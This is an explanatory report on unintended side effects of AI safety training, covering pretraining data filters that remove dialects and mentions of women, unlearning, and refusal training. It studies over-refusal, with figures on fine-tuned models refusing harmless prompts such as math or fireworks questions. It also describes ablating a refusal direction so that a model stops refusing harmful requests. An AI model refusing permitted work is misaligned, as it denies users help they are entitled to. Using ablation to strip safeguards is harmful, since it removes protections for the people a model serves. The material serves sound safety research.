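# Collateral behavior changes caused by AI safety training: how to predict, detect and attribute them

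## What a collateral shift is and how models are changed for safety

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to be less harmful, and this training sometimes changes behavior they did not intend to change. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from three small open models that safety training discouraging them from calling themselves conscious also makes them attribute less mind to animals and weakens their stated belief in God. Scores on a general knowledge test did not change.

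A safety intervention is any deliberate change that developers make to a model or its training data to reduce harm. If the intervention also changes something developers did not target, that unintended change is a collateral shift. Deciding whether a change is a collateral shift requires some knowledge of what developers do to a model and when.

### The stages of training

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Training adjusts the weights in stages, and each stage starts with the weights from the previous one.

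In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the whole process. The team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific writing and text in many languages, then on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, a step developers call mid-training. The resulting base model is fluent and contains a great deal of knowledge, but it does not yet behave like an assistant.

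Developers intervene at this stage by choosing the training text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes this text as filtered for quality and safety, and lists keyword rules and classifier models among the tools the company may use to remove unlawful material. Filters remove whole documents or passages, including any harmless content in them.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further to imitate example answers to prompts. This takes much less data than pretraining. The developers of a 3-billion-parameter open model used 2.3 million instruction-response pairs, according to *Instella* (2025). *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as shaping how a model responds more than adding raw ability. To teach refusals, developers include harmful requests paired with answers that decline them.

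Preference training then moves the model toward answers that people, or other models used in their place, ranked higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a separate network that predicts how much people would like an answer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the ranked answers. Instella's developers used DPO to make its answers "helpful, accurate, and safe". When one stage combines goals like this, it can be hard to say which part of it is safety training. The rankings also depend on who does the ranking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions workers the company engages through data platforms to select preferred answers.

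Unlearning updates a trained model's weights to remove specified knowledge, such as how to culture a dangerous virus. Developers use two collections of text, a forget set covering the knowledge to remove and a retain set covering the knowledge to keep. The retain set can protect only the knowledge that developers thought to include in it.

Developers also put safeguards around a model without changing its weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, and Anthropic sells them as two products because one has stricter filters on topics such as biology and computer security. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests and also runs separate classifiers that monitor the conversation. When an answer is blocked, the user may not be able to tell whether the model or a filter blocked it, so anyone investigating a collateral shift in the model has to rule out the filters first.

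### Target, intended effect and shift

The target is the behavior or knowledge that developers mean to change, as written down beforehand. A change in the target is the intended effect. A collateral shift is a change that the intervention causes in behavior outside the target, and it may be harmful, harmless or welcome. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction between an intervention's main objective and its other effects, and they apply it both to unlearning and to changes unrelated to safety.

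The intended changes need to be written down beforehand because the same change can be intended in one case and collateral in another. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that, for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, its refusals can become more conservative and cover a broader range of requests with both harmless and harmful uses. For a flagged user, an extra refusal of such a request is the intended effect. If the same training made the model refuse more of these requests from everybody else, that would be a collateral shift. Without a written target, a developer could later describe the extra refusals as caution.

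To measure a shift, researchers divide the test prompts into slices. A slice is a part of the test set defined by one attribute, such as a language, a dialect, a user group or a topic. The shift on slice g is a subtraction:

Δ(g) = S(treated model, g) − S(untreated model, g)

S can be any score, such as the share of correct answers, the share of prompts that the model refuses, or an average rating on a questionnaire. The treated model is the one that went through the intervention. The untreated model is ideally a control model, which had the same training except for the ingredient under study, but few researchers can afford to train one. Many use the base model instead, so Δ(g) measures the effect of everything done after pretraining, safety-related or not. Kim and colleagues made their untreated model by disabling refusal inside the finished model, to simulate one without safety training.

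A shift is uniform when Δ(g) is about the same on every slice, and uneven when it differs. A shift can be uneven even if no group loses. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) had models guess a secret word from the transcript of a guessing game. After supervised fine-tuning, one model improved by 29.3 points on games between American speakers of English, by 20.3 on Nigerian games and by 15.2 on Indian ones. The model had performed about equally badly on all three sets of games before fine-tuning, but afterward it performed much better on the American ones. A developer who looks only for losses will miss this unevenness, which is measured by the difference between two shifts, Δ(g) − Δ(h).

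### Hard cases

Suppose a model trained to refuse questions about making explosives also refuses to tell a pupil why fireworks have different colors. This false refusal comes from the same training and concerns a closely related topic, but it is still a collateral shift because the target was harmful requests and the pupil's request is harmless. OpenAI reports unnecessary refusals of harmless requests alongside the safe handling of unsafe ones, and Anthropic also tests for over-refusal. A model may refuse some harmless requests before safety training, so only the increase over the untreated model is due to the intervention.

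A general loss of ability is also a collateral shift. Researchers call the loss of skills during preference training an "alignment tax". If the loss is spread evenly, it is a uniform shift, which is the kind of collateral shift that ordinary benchmarks are best able to catch. In unlearning, losing what is in the forget set is intended, so only losses beyond it are collateral.

A collateral shift can be an improvement. The developers of Tülu 2, an open model, set out to build an English assistant, but Ryan and colleagues found that the model also got better at answering questions in most of the nine languages they tested. They traced the gain to the fine-tuning data, about 13.1 percent of which was not English. The gain counts as collateral because it was not a stated goal. Most of the fine-tuning data taught the model to follow instructions, so the shift belongs more to assistant training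 in general than to its safety part. Such gains are worth recording because a developer who does not know where one came from can destroy it by cleaning the data.

A bias that was already in the base model is the case most likely to be mistaken for a collateral shift. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, followed social stereotypes through more than 780 saved stages of training. They gave models pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent, and recorded which sentence the model gave the higher probability. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the preference for stereotypes formed within roughly the first 7 percent of pretraining, and later stages barely changed the overall score. Such a bias may harm users, but the subtraction gives a Δ near zero, so it is not a collateral shift caused by later safety training.

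On a different test, though, the later stages of training do add bias. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared the base and finished versions of ten models as recruiters. Each prompt contained a job vacancy and two applicants, and the researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to signal race, gender and age. They estimated the change in bias against older applicants as Δ(older) − Δ(younger), with statistical controls. The estimate was −3.6 percentage points overall and negative in eight of the ten models. In one of them, Granite 4, the penalty for older applicants rose from zero to 10 points. Shifts by race were much less consistent and nearly disappeared when the researchers excluded two unusual models. Part of the age bias in the finished models therefore counts as a shift caused by training after the base model. Bone and colleagues suspect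 that supervised fine-tuning caused it, based on one model family with public intermediate versions, but they did not separate the effect of its safety examples from that of the other examples.

Finding a bias in the base model rules out only the later training stages as its original source. If developers filtered the pretraining data for safety, the base model has already been changed for safety, and the filter may have caused some of its biases. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 recipes for pretraining data and found that removing Reddit text brought gender bias scores closer to neutral on both of their tests, but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two. Those recipes varied sources and quality filters, not safety filters, so this is only evidence that data selection can shift bias in ways that are hard to predict.

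### Activations and directions

Some of the evidence on collateral shifts comes from inside the model. A model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The 7-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model has 36 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers. Each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, just as two numbers give a point on a map.

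A direction is a line in this space along which some concept or behavior varies. The usual way to find one is simple. In Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, the researchers fed a model harmful and harmless requests, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting arrow points from "harmless" to "harmful", and the model's refusals depend on it. Call the arrow r, scaled to length one. Researchers can then do two things to an activation x while the model is running:

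x′ = x − (r · x) r  (ablation)

x′ = x + a r  (steering)

Ablation removes the part of x that lies along r. Ablating the refusal direction makes the model stop refusing harmful requests, which is how Kim and colleagues simulated a model without safety training. Steering adds a chosen amount a of r to x, which strengthens the behavior, or weakens it if a is negative.

A collateral shift could arise when the directions for two behaviors are not at right angles. Let s be the direction of some other behavior, also of length one, and θ the angle between r and s. Steering by a along r moves the activation along s by a cos θ. This is zero if the two directions are at right angles, positive if the angle is smaller, and negative if it is larger. Safety training that pushes activations along one direction might also move them along others in the same way.

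This picture is useful but too simple. It implies that side effects are symmetric, because the angle from r to s is the same as the angle from s to r. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behavior affected others, across 67 behaviors in three open models. The side effects were often asymmetric, and similarity measures could not account for them. An angle can therefore suggest which behaviors to test, but it cannot replace testing them.

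Directions persist through training well enough to make before-and-after comparisons possible. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits appear early in pretraining and still work after the later stages of training, even though the earliest directions are only loosely aligned with the final ones (a cosine of about 0.3, where 1 would be identical).

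### Why averages hide a shift

Developers often summarize a model by its average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. The average weights each slice by its share w of the prompts, so the change in the average is a weighted sum of the shifts:

Δ(average) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + …

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts, 20 of them in a particular dialect, and safety training lowers accuracy on those 20 by 20 points and changes nothing else. The average falls by 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points, or four answers in a thousand. For a model that gets about 70 percent right, drawing a new set of 1,000 prompts would typically move the average by more than a point by chance. If accuracy on the other 98 percent of prompts rises by half a point, the average rises by 0.09 points and the developer reports an improvement. Reporting the dialect separately is not enough, because the whole loss is four answers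 out of twenty, so the benchmark also needs more prompts in that dialect.

Something similar happens in real model updates. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 benchmark questions to successive OpenAI models, 50 times each, to tell lasting changes from lucky answers. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on a test of instruction following rose by 1.9 points, but on 8.3 percent of the prompts the newer model was reliably worse, with its chance of passing down by at least 20 points. These were general upgrades, so the figures don't isolate the effect of safety training, but an average can also rise after safety training while results on some prompts get worse.

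A model's average score on a benchmark can also change because the mix of questions changed, even if the model did not. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) examined 19 benchmarks and removed some of the questions of overrepresented kinds. The average hardly changed where performance had been even across subjects, but it often changed by a statistically significant amount where performance had been uneven, as on a test of medical research questions.

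A benchmark can also omit a slice entirely. Fixed benchmarks score models on dimensions their curators chose in advance, as Pope and colleagues point out, and a new kind of shift may fall outside all of them. The knowledge test in the opening example has no questions about how much of a mind a cheetah has. That slice therefore has zero weight in the average score, and a shift there of any size leaves the score unchanged.

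## Filtering training data: which people and subjects go out with the harmful text

Safety filters remove some harmless text from the pretraining data along with the harmful text. This loss counts as a collateral shift only if it changes how the trained model behaves. Most studies of filters examine only the data and don't train a control model, so they show which people and subjects a filter removes, but not whether a model trained on the remaining text is worse.

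### How filters pick out text

*Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) sorts most toxicity filters into lists of blocked web addresses, lists of blocked words, and classifiers. Address lists remove whole websites, which works against pornography, but much offensive text appears on ordinary sites.

A word-list filter removes any document that contains a listed word. The developers of C4, a collection of web pages used to train several well-known earlier models, applied a public list of obscene words. The filter ignores context, so it removes an essay about a slur along with insults that use it. Every use of "bitch" that Arnett and colleagues found in a set of historical newspapers referred to a female dog or some other animal.

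A toxicity classifier is a small model trained on texts that people have labeled toxic or harmless. It gives each new text a probability of being toxic, and developers drop the texts above some threshold, often 0.8. The classifier relies on whatever separated the two piles of examples. In the simplest version, each word in a text multiplies the odds that the text is toxic by

P(word | toxic) / P(word | harmless)

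Suppose the name of a religious minority appears in 2 percent of the toxic examples, mostly in insults, and in 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. A mention of the group then multiplies the estimated odds that a text is toxic by four. This raises a news report's estimated probability of being toxic from 50 to 80 percent, and the filter removes it. Real classifiers are more complicated but make similar mistakes. Arnett and colleagues tested one that was too sensitive to words such as "fear" and "army" and gave higher toxicity scores to texts with many capital letters.

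A dialect can raise the score in the same way if the people who labeled the examples mistook its ordinary expressions for rudeness. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which annotators' prejudices led them to label African American Language as toxic too often.

Developers usually run quality classifiers on the same data. They train a classifier to distinguish random web pages from sources they consider good, such as Wikipedia, books or pages that Reddit users upvoted, and then drop the pages that look least like the good sources. Developers use these filters to remove junk, not as a safety measure. The filters can still remove pages written in a dialect, because those pages look little like Wikipedia.

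### Mentions of women and men

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports on English language models and identifies eight approaches to keeping harmful text out of training data. It lists ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports mention no such filter, and notes that few developers now publish their code or filtered data. Outsiders therefore have to rerun the public filters to study what filtering removes.

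Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven of these filters on five samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each sample had about 103,000 English documents. They looked up the people named in the documents in Wikidata, a public database, and sorted them by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin. The post-colonial group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. This gave about 128,000 mentions per sample. The table lists the share of mentions that each filter removed and the resulting change in women's share of all mentions, calculated from the counts.

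| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Change in women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | −0.3 points |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.0 |
| Perspective API (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.0 |
| FastText (toxicity) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% | −0.1 |
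| Quality, modeled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | +0.6 |
| Quality, modeled on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | +3.2 |

The word list used for C4 removed mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate for Western men, which sounds like a large distortion. But before filtering, women accounted for 27,477 of 128,025 mentions, or 21.5 percent. After it they accounted for about 26,386 of 124,728, or 21.2 percent. The reason is easy to see if p is women's share before filtering, r_w and r_m are the removal rates for all women and all men, and r is the overall removal rate:

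Change in share = p(1 − p)(r_m − r_w) / (1 − r)

Here the filter removes about 4.0 percent of mentions of women (r_w) and about 2.2 percent of mentions of men (r_m), so women's share changes by 0.215 × 0.785 × (−0.018) / 0.974, or about −0.003. A filter that removes only a small fraction of each group's mentions cannot change the mix much, even if its removal rates are very unequal. By contrast, the OpenWebText filter removed 44 percent of mentions of men and 33 percent of mentions of women, and women's share rose to 24.7 percent.

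Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that word lists and toxicity classifiers systematically increase the underrepresentation of women. All five of these filters removed women at a higher overall rate than men, although the gap for Perspective API is only about 0.02 points. The effects are small, the largest being 0.3 points. If the C4 word list and the OpenWebText filter act independently, a developer who ran the first and then the second would end up with women at about 24 percent of mentions, more than before filtering.

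They set the quality filters aside because these filters do not reliably remove harmful text. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85 percent of all sentences but more than 90 percent of those the safety filters had flagged. That is a good reason not to blame safety filtering for the loss of men. But a model trains on the text that remains after all the filters, and the choice of quality filter affects women's share of that text far more than the choice of word list does.

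The 0.3-point figure probably understates the effect of the C4 word list, for two reasons. First, Stranisci and Hardmeier dropped only the sentences with a listed word, whereas C4's developers dropped the whole document, so C4 lost more text. Second, the losses are concentrated. Among Western women, the occupation that the safety filters removed most often was "pornographic actor", which is not among their five most common occupations in the samples. For men, the removed occupations looked much like those in the text before filtering.

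The gap in the occupation figures is also hard to call a side effect if much of it comes from removing pornography, which is what the developers wanted the filter to do. Some of the removals were surely mistakes. The most frequent matches on the C4 list include "dick", which is also a man's name, and those on the HateBase list include "married to", which appears in many harmless biographies. The study does not report how many of the removed sentences were harmless, so it cannot show how much of the gap was intended and how much was collateral. It also covers only people with a Wikidata entry, so it would not detect a filter that removed text about nurses or immigrants in general.

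### African American Language

The same kind of filter can do much more damage to a rare slice of the data. Deas and colleagues studied African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, in 12 open collections of pretraining text. They used a classifier to label the documents in which this was the most likely variety, and these made up less than 0.2 percent of every collection.

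C4 exists in versions with and without the block list, so comparing them shows the list's effect. The unfiltered version has 447,032 labeled documents out of about 395 million, and the filtered version has 280,604 out of about 365 million. The block list removed 37 percent of the labeled documents and 8 percent of all documents, and the variety's share fell from 0.113 to 0.077 percent. This drop is smaller in percentage points than the one for women, but the variety lost a third of its share, while women lost between 1 and 2 percent of theirs. Dodge, Sap and colleagues had reported a disproportionate loss of this variety from C4 in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). Arnett and colleagues also cite their work for the finding that blocking pornographic content removes text by or about LGBTQ+ people.

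The label is not very reliable, though. Three native speakers of African American Language, all with a background in linguistics, judged 1,054 of the documents that the classifier had rated at least 50 percent likely to be in that variety. They found features of it in 45 percent of the documents at the bottom of that range, but in only 23 percent at the top, where the classifier was most confident. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The 37 percent removal rate therefore applies to documents that a classifier developed on Twitter posts labeled as African American Language. The rate for documents actually written in it could be higher or lower.

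Separate evidence suggests that the block list also removed genuine examples. Deas and colleagues ran a second classifier that detects 17 grammatical constructions, and all of them were less frequent after filtering. Their ranking by frequency also changed. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most frequent construction before filtering but was far less common afterward. Because use of these constructions varies with region and class, the researchers suggest that the filter may affect some speakers more than others.

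The block list also had some of its intended effect. The annotators judged fewer texts in the filtered version to be stereotyped or unsuitable for a language model to produce. But they hardly agreed with each other on these two questions, so the size of this benefit is uncertain.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automated filters from recent data pipelines on web documents that the classifier had labeled, with a probability of at least 80 percent, as either African American Language or White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 gave the African American documents lower average scores, which makes removal more likely. This result is weaker than it looks, for several reasons:

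- Only one of the 16 is a toxicity filter. One detects English and the others grade quality, so most of the result is not about safety filtering.
- In C4, the native speakers found features of the variety in fewer than a third of the documents above the 80 percent mark. If that also holds for the test documents, many are lists of names and search terms, and a quality filter ought to reject those.
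- A lower average score is not a removal rate. How many documents a developer loses depends on the threshold.

The researchers also ran the filters on text whose source they knew. Eleven of the 16 filters gave transcripts of natural conversation higher scores than both song lyrics and tweets. That is mildly reassuring, but the web has few such transcripts for a filter to keep. The test also included no White Mainstream English from the same three sources, so it cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of genre.

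### Reweighting what is left

A developer can correct the mix without putting the harmful text back. The method is reweighting: documents of a kind that the filter removed too often count for more in training. If a filter removed a fraction r_g of group g, each surviving document from that group gets the weight

w_g = 1 / (1 − r_g)

With the C4 block list, a surviving document in African American Language would get a weight of 1 / 0.63, or about 1.6, compared with 1.08 for the average document. If the groups are unlabeled, a developer can train a classifier to tell the unfiltered data from the filtered data. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier gives document x a probability c(x) of coming from the unfiltered set, the weight is c(x) / (1 − c(x)). Documents of a kind that the filter has made scarce get a large weight, because the classifier gives them a high probability of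 coming from the unfiltered set.

OpenAI reported in 2022 that filtering the training images for DALL-E 2, its image generator, had worsened the imbalance between men and women, and that reweighting corrected it.

Reweighting cannot recover content if a filter removes every document of some kind. The documents that remain may also be a poor sample of those removed. Among the documents in filtered C4 with features of African American Language, the annotators judged that 51 percent were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the variety on social media. Giving these documents a weight of 1.6 would teach a model more of the imitation. Reweighting also restores only the proportions of the unfiltered data, in which women were just 21.5 percent of the people mentioned.

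Arnett and colleagues propose keeping more of the text when filtering old public-domain books and newspapers, where text is scarce and prejudice is common. Their classifier grades each passage from 0 to 3 on five kinds of harm, such as racial or religious bias. Passages with low grades stay in the training data with a content warning, and a language model rewrites the most harmful passages. Rewriting would preserve a document's subject matter, though probably not its dialect.

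### What happens to models trained on filtered text

The studies so far in this section measured data. We would expect a model that has read less of a dialect to handle it less well, but this needs testing because large models learn a good deal from rare examples. In an early test, Xu, Pathak and colleagues found that making language models less toxic also made them worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority groups (*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, 2021). However, they detoxified models that had already been pretrained, so their result does not isolate the effect of filtering the pretraining data.

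Filtering out toxic text can also weaken a later safety measure. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from another research group, one of which had been pretrained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The two had similar average scores on four general benchmarks, but when the prompt included examples of harmful answers to elicit another, the filtered model produced one substantially more often. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs examples of bad behavior in its training data to learn to avoid it. On this view, filtering works well against precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but poorly against attitudes and styles.

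In their main experiment, which was on facts, they trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on topics close to biological weapons, such as altering viruses. A language model first extracted 6,178 technical terms from research papers on these topics. The strong filter removed every document containing two or more of the terms, or 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. A two-stage filter sent these documents to a classifier and removed only those the classifier flagged.

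With the strong filter, the average score on questions about the risky topics fell from 39.7 to 29.9 percent. The average on four general benchmarks fell by half a point, while the three models with other combinations of the two filters scored slightly above the unfiltered one. Most of their gain came from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, on which one filtered model gained 7 points. Removing virology should not improve that skill, so differences of a few points between these models may have little to do with the filter. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, all four filtered models scored between 0.1 and 1.8 points lower than the unfiltered one. MMLU has some questions on virology, so part of this loss may be intended.

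Harmless subjects closest to the filter's target are most at risk. O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU's high-school and college biology questions to measure the biology worth keeping, but their conclusion that filtering caused no apparent net loss covers only abilities outside biology.

Some of the removed text was not about biology. In a test set of research papers and web documents, only 44 percent of what the word list flagged was on target. The two-stage filter made similar mistakes, because the researchers set its threshold so low that the classifier removed documents with as little as about a 1 percent probability of being on target. These included an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament abandoned because of COVID-19, a news item on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmers' discussion of how to make software harder to reverse-engineer. The filter often removed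 non-technical writing about the pandemic. If this filter caused a collateral shift, questions about how the pandemic affected sport, trade and everyday life would be a good way to look for it, but the benchmarks were not designed to test that. O'Brien and colleagues warn of unpredictable effects "beyond the scope of standard benchmarks".

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A more precise filter should take less harmless text with it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighboring subject to protect. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Some trained on data from which a classifier had removed whole medical documents. For others, the classifier picked out single tokens, and the training loss left those out:

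Loss = Σ mₜ × (−log P(token t | earlier tokens))

Here mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the medical words as context but is not trained to predict them. A stricter version also replaced each medical token with a blank marker, so the model never saw it. If one paragraph of a news story is about a disease, both versions keep all the other paragraphs.

To compare the two approaches, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with filters of varying strictness, which removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. For the same loss in medicine, token filtering harmed biology less than the other approach did. In the largest models, both kinds of filtering lowered scores on two medical exams to about the level of guessing. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and had no effect on other sciences or on subjects outside science. This study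 is the best evidence so far on how far the damage from a knowledge filter spreads, because the researchers trained the models themselves and separately measured biology, the nearest harmless subject. However, the models are small by current standards, and stricter filters lowered performance in all subjects.

The filters also changed how the models responded to later training. Rathi and Radford trained their largest chat models to refuse consumer health questions while still answering ordinary requests. A model that had learned nothing about medicine should still be able to decline medical questions. The model trained with token removal did this well, refusing health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. But the model trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.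 These false refusals would not have appeared in a test of the model before refusal training.

Rathi and Radford argue that token removal succeeds because the model only has to distinguish the kinds of text it has trained on from the kinds it has not, which is easier than recognizing a subject. Document filtering may blur that distinction because it leaves medical words in documents about other subjects, but the experiment did not test this. The explanation also implies that a model will have trouble distinguishing two subjects that were both filtered out, and the filtered models were indeed poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filters out two dangerous subjects may therefore find it hard to train the model to treat them differently. Unlearning can remove knowledge after pretraining instead, but in this study a small amount of further training on medical text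 restored the knowledge more easily after unlearning than after filtering.

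## Refusal training: uneven refusals across topics, identities, dialects and languages

Controlled experiments show that training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse many more harmless ones, because it can learn to react to the wording of harmful requests as well as to the harm. The evidence that false refusals affect some groups and languages more than others is weaker, because most studies compare only finished models.

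### Learning the wording of harmful requests

Suppose a training set contains a request that begins "Explain the steps" and asks how to break into an office filing cabinet and steal documents, followed by a refusal. The theft is the reason to refuse, but training raises the probability of a refusal given the whole text, including the opening phrase and the mentions of an office and a filing cabinet. This one example doesn't show which part matters. The model can learn that only from other examples, such as harmless requests about filing cabinets with helpful answers.

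The mathematics of a single training step shows how refusals spread. Let g(x) be the gradient for prompt x, a list of how strongly each weight affects the log-probability of refusing x. Training on a harmful prompt x moves the weights a small distance η along g(x), which changes the log-probability of refusing some other prompt x′ by about

Δ log P(refusal | x′) ≈ η g(x′) · g(x)

If the model processes the two prompts in similar ways, the product is large and positive, and the model becomes more likely to refuse both. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked a related measure of similarity during safety training and found it was particularly high between toxic prompts and harmless ones that look toxic. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probability of refusing even an ordinary prompt reached about 10 percent in the early and middle phases of training.

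Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested whether the harmless parts of the training prompts cause refusals. They had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt without the harmful intent, keeping as much of the rest as possible. The filing-cabinet request became one about retrieving documents "legally and securely". They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that had previously refused very little, using a loss with two parts:

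Loss = α × (loss on refusals of harmful prompts) + (1 − α) × (loss on helpful answers to harmless prompts)

Before this training, the model refused 3.6 percent of the harmless rewrites. After training on refusals alone (α = 1), it refused all of them. With α = 0.2, which gives most of the weight to helpful answers, it still refused 71 percent. When GPT-4o reworded the rewrites freely, dropping details such as the filing cabinet, the rate fell to 45 percent. The model was more likely to refuse harmless prompts that were closer to the harmful training prompts.

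The model's refusals of harmless questions depended heavily on the choice of harmless training data. When Xue and colleagues used about 22,000 general instructions as the harmless data, refusals rose from 0 to 96 percent on school mathematics problems and from 0.8 to 99 percent on database questions. When they instead used 248 harmless prompts made from the harmful ones, the model refused 1 percent of the mathematics problems and 5 percent of the database questions. However, on one benchmark of harmful prompts, the model failed to refuse 8.0 percent after training with these 248 prompts, compared with 1.4 percent after training with the general instructions and 86 percent before training.

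No developer would release a model that refuses almost everything, even arithmetic, so these figures are evidence of a cause but a poor guide to the size of the shift in commercial models. The training method also affects how far refusals spread. Under reinforcement learning with the same general instructions, refusals of mathematics problems stayed at zero, but refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful rose from 17 to 98 percent, which a developer who checked only ordinary tasks would have missed.

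### The stock refusal sentence

Many refusals in safety datasets open with a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then give a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the answers to the harmful requests. They trained some copies of each model on the stock sentence alone, some on the reason alone, and some on both. A model trained on reasons alone still declines to help. For example, when asked how to blow up a house, it responds that this is illegal and dangerous.

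The table gives the share of prompts that two of the models answered. The harmless prompts, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?", look like harmful ones.

| Model and training answers | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, MaliciousInstruct | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, stock sentence and reason | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, stock sentence only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
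| Llama 3.1 8B, reason only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B, stock sentence and reason | 1% | 0% | 49% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B, stock sentence only | 5% | 1% | 56% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B, reason only | 4% | 6% | 75% | 77% |

With the stock sentence removed and the reason kept, the models answered 19 to 32 percentage points more of the harmless prompts and 0 to 6 points more of the harmful ones. They answered even more of the harmless prompts when the reason named the requested act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") instead of referring to "this kind of behavior". Llama then answered 80 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts.

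Using the same opening for every safety answer seems to cause much of the refusal of harmless prompts, perhaps because a few words in the prompt can determine whether the model produces that opening. The word "sorry" is not the main cause. When Kim and Kim replaced the stock sentence with "Thank you for asking!", Llama still answered only 44 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts. With 15 different wordings of the refusal, it answered 55 percent.

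The researchers removed words from harmless prompts and measured the effect on each model's choice of first word in its response. For the model trained on both parts of the refusal, risky-sounding words had the most influence in 48 of 79 XSTest prompts, and words that carried the meaning had the most influence in only 7. For the model trained on reasons alone, words that carried the meaning had the most influence in 78 of the 79.

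They also attached the stock sentence only to training examples containing a particular word. When that word was "shoot", the model answered 72 percent of harmless prompts about shooting, such as photography prompts, compared with 88 to 90 percent when they attached the sentence to examples containing other words. The effects for "drug", "kill", "money" and "steal" were in the same direction but mostly smaller. Each test had only 50 prompts, so each prompt accounts for two percentage points.

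This is good evidence that refusal training causes false refusals through surface cues, because the copies differ only in the answers they were trained on. But the main comparison does not include a copy trained without the harmful requests, so it does not measure how many false refusals the training adds in total.

### Whether refusals share one mechanism

If every kind of refusal used the same internal mechanism, training a model to refuse one topic could raise refusals everywhere. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues examined this possibility in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), using 11 sets of prompts and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The sets included hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, requests too vague to answer, and questions that treat the model as a person. They found a direction for each set, using the method that Kim, Street and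 colleagues applied to harmful requests.

The cosine similarity between pairs of the 11 directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly orthogonal. But steering along almost any of them made the models refuse both harmful and harmless prompts. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. The direction derived from vague requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the one derived from questions about the model as a person produced reminders that the model is not human.

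In 26 of 33 combinations of model and direction, ablating the direction for one kind of refusal undid less than 20 percent of the refusals of harmful prompts. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets undid 70 to 87 percent. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a core of internal features, with additional features for particular topics and styles.

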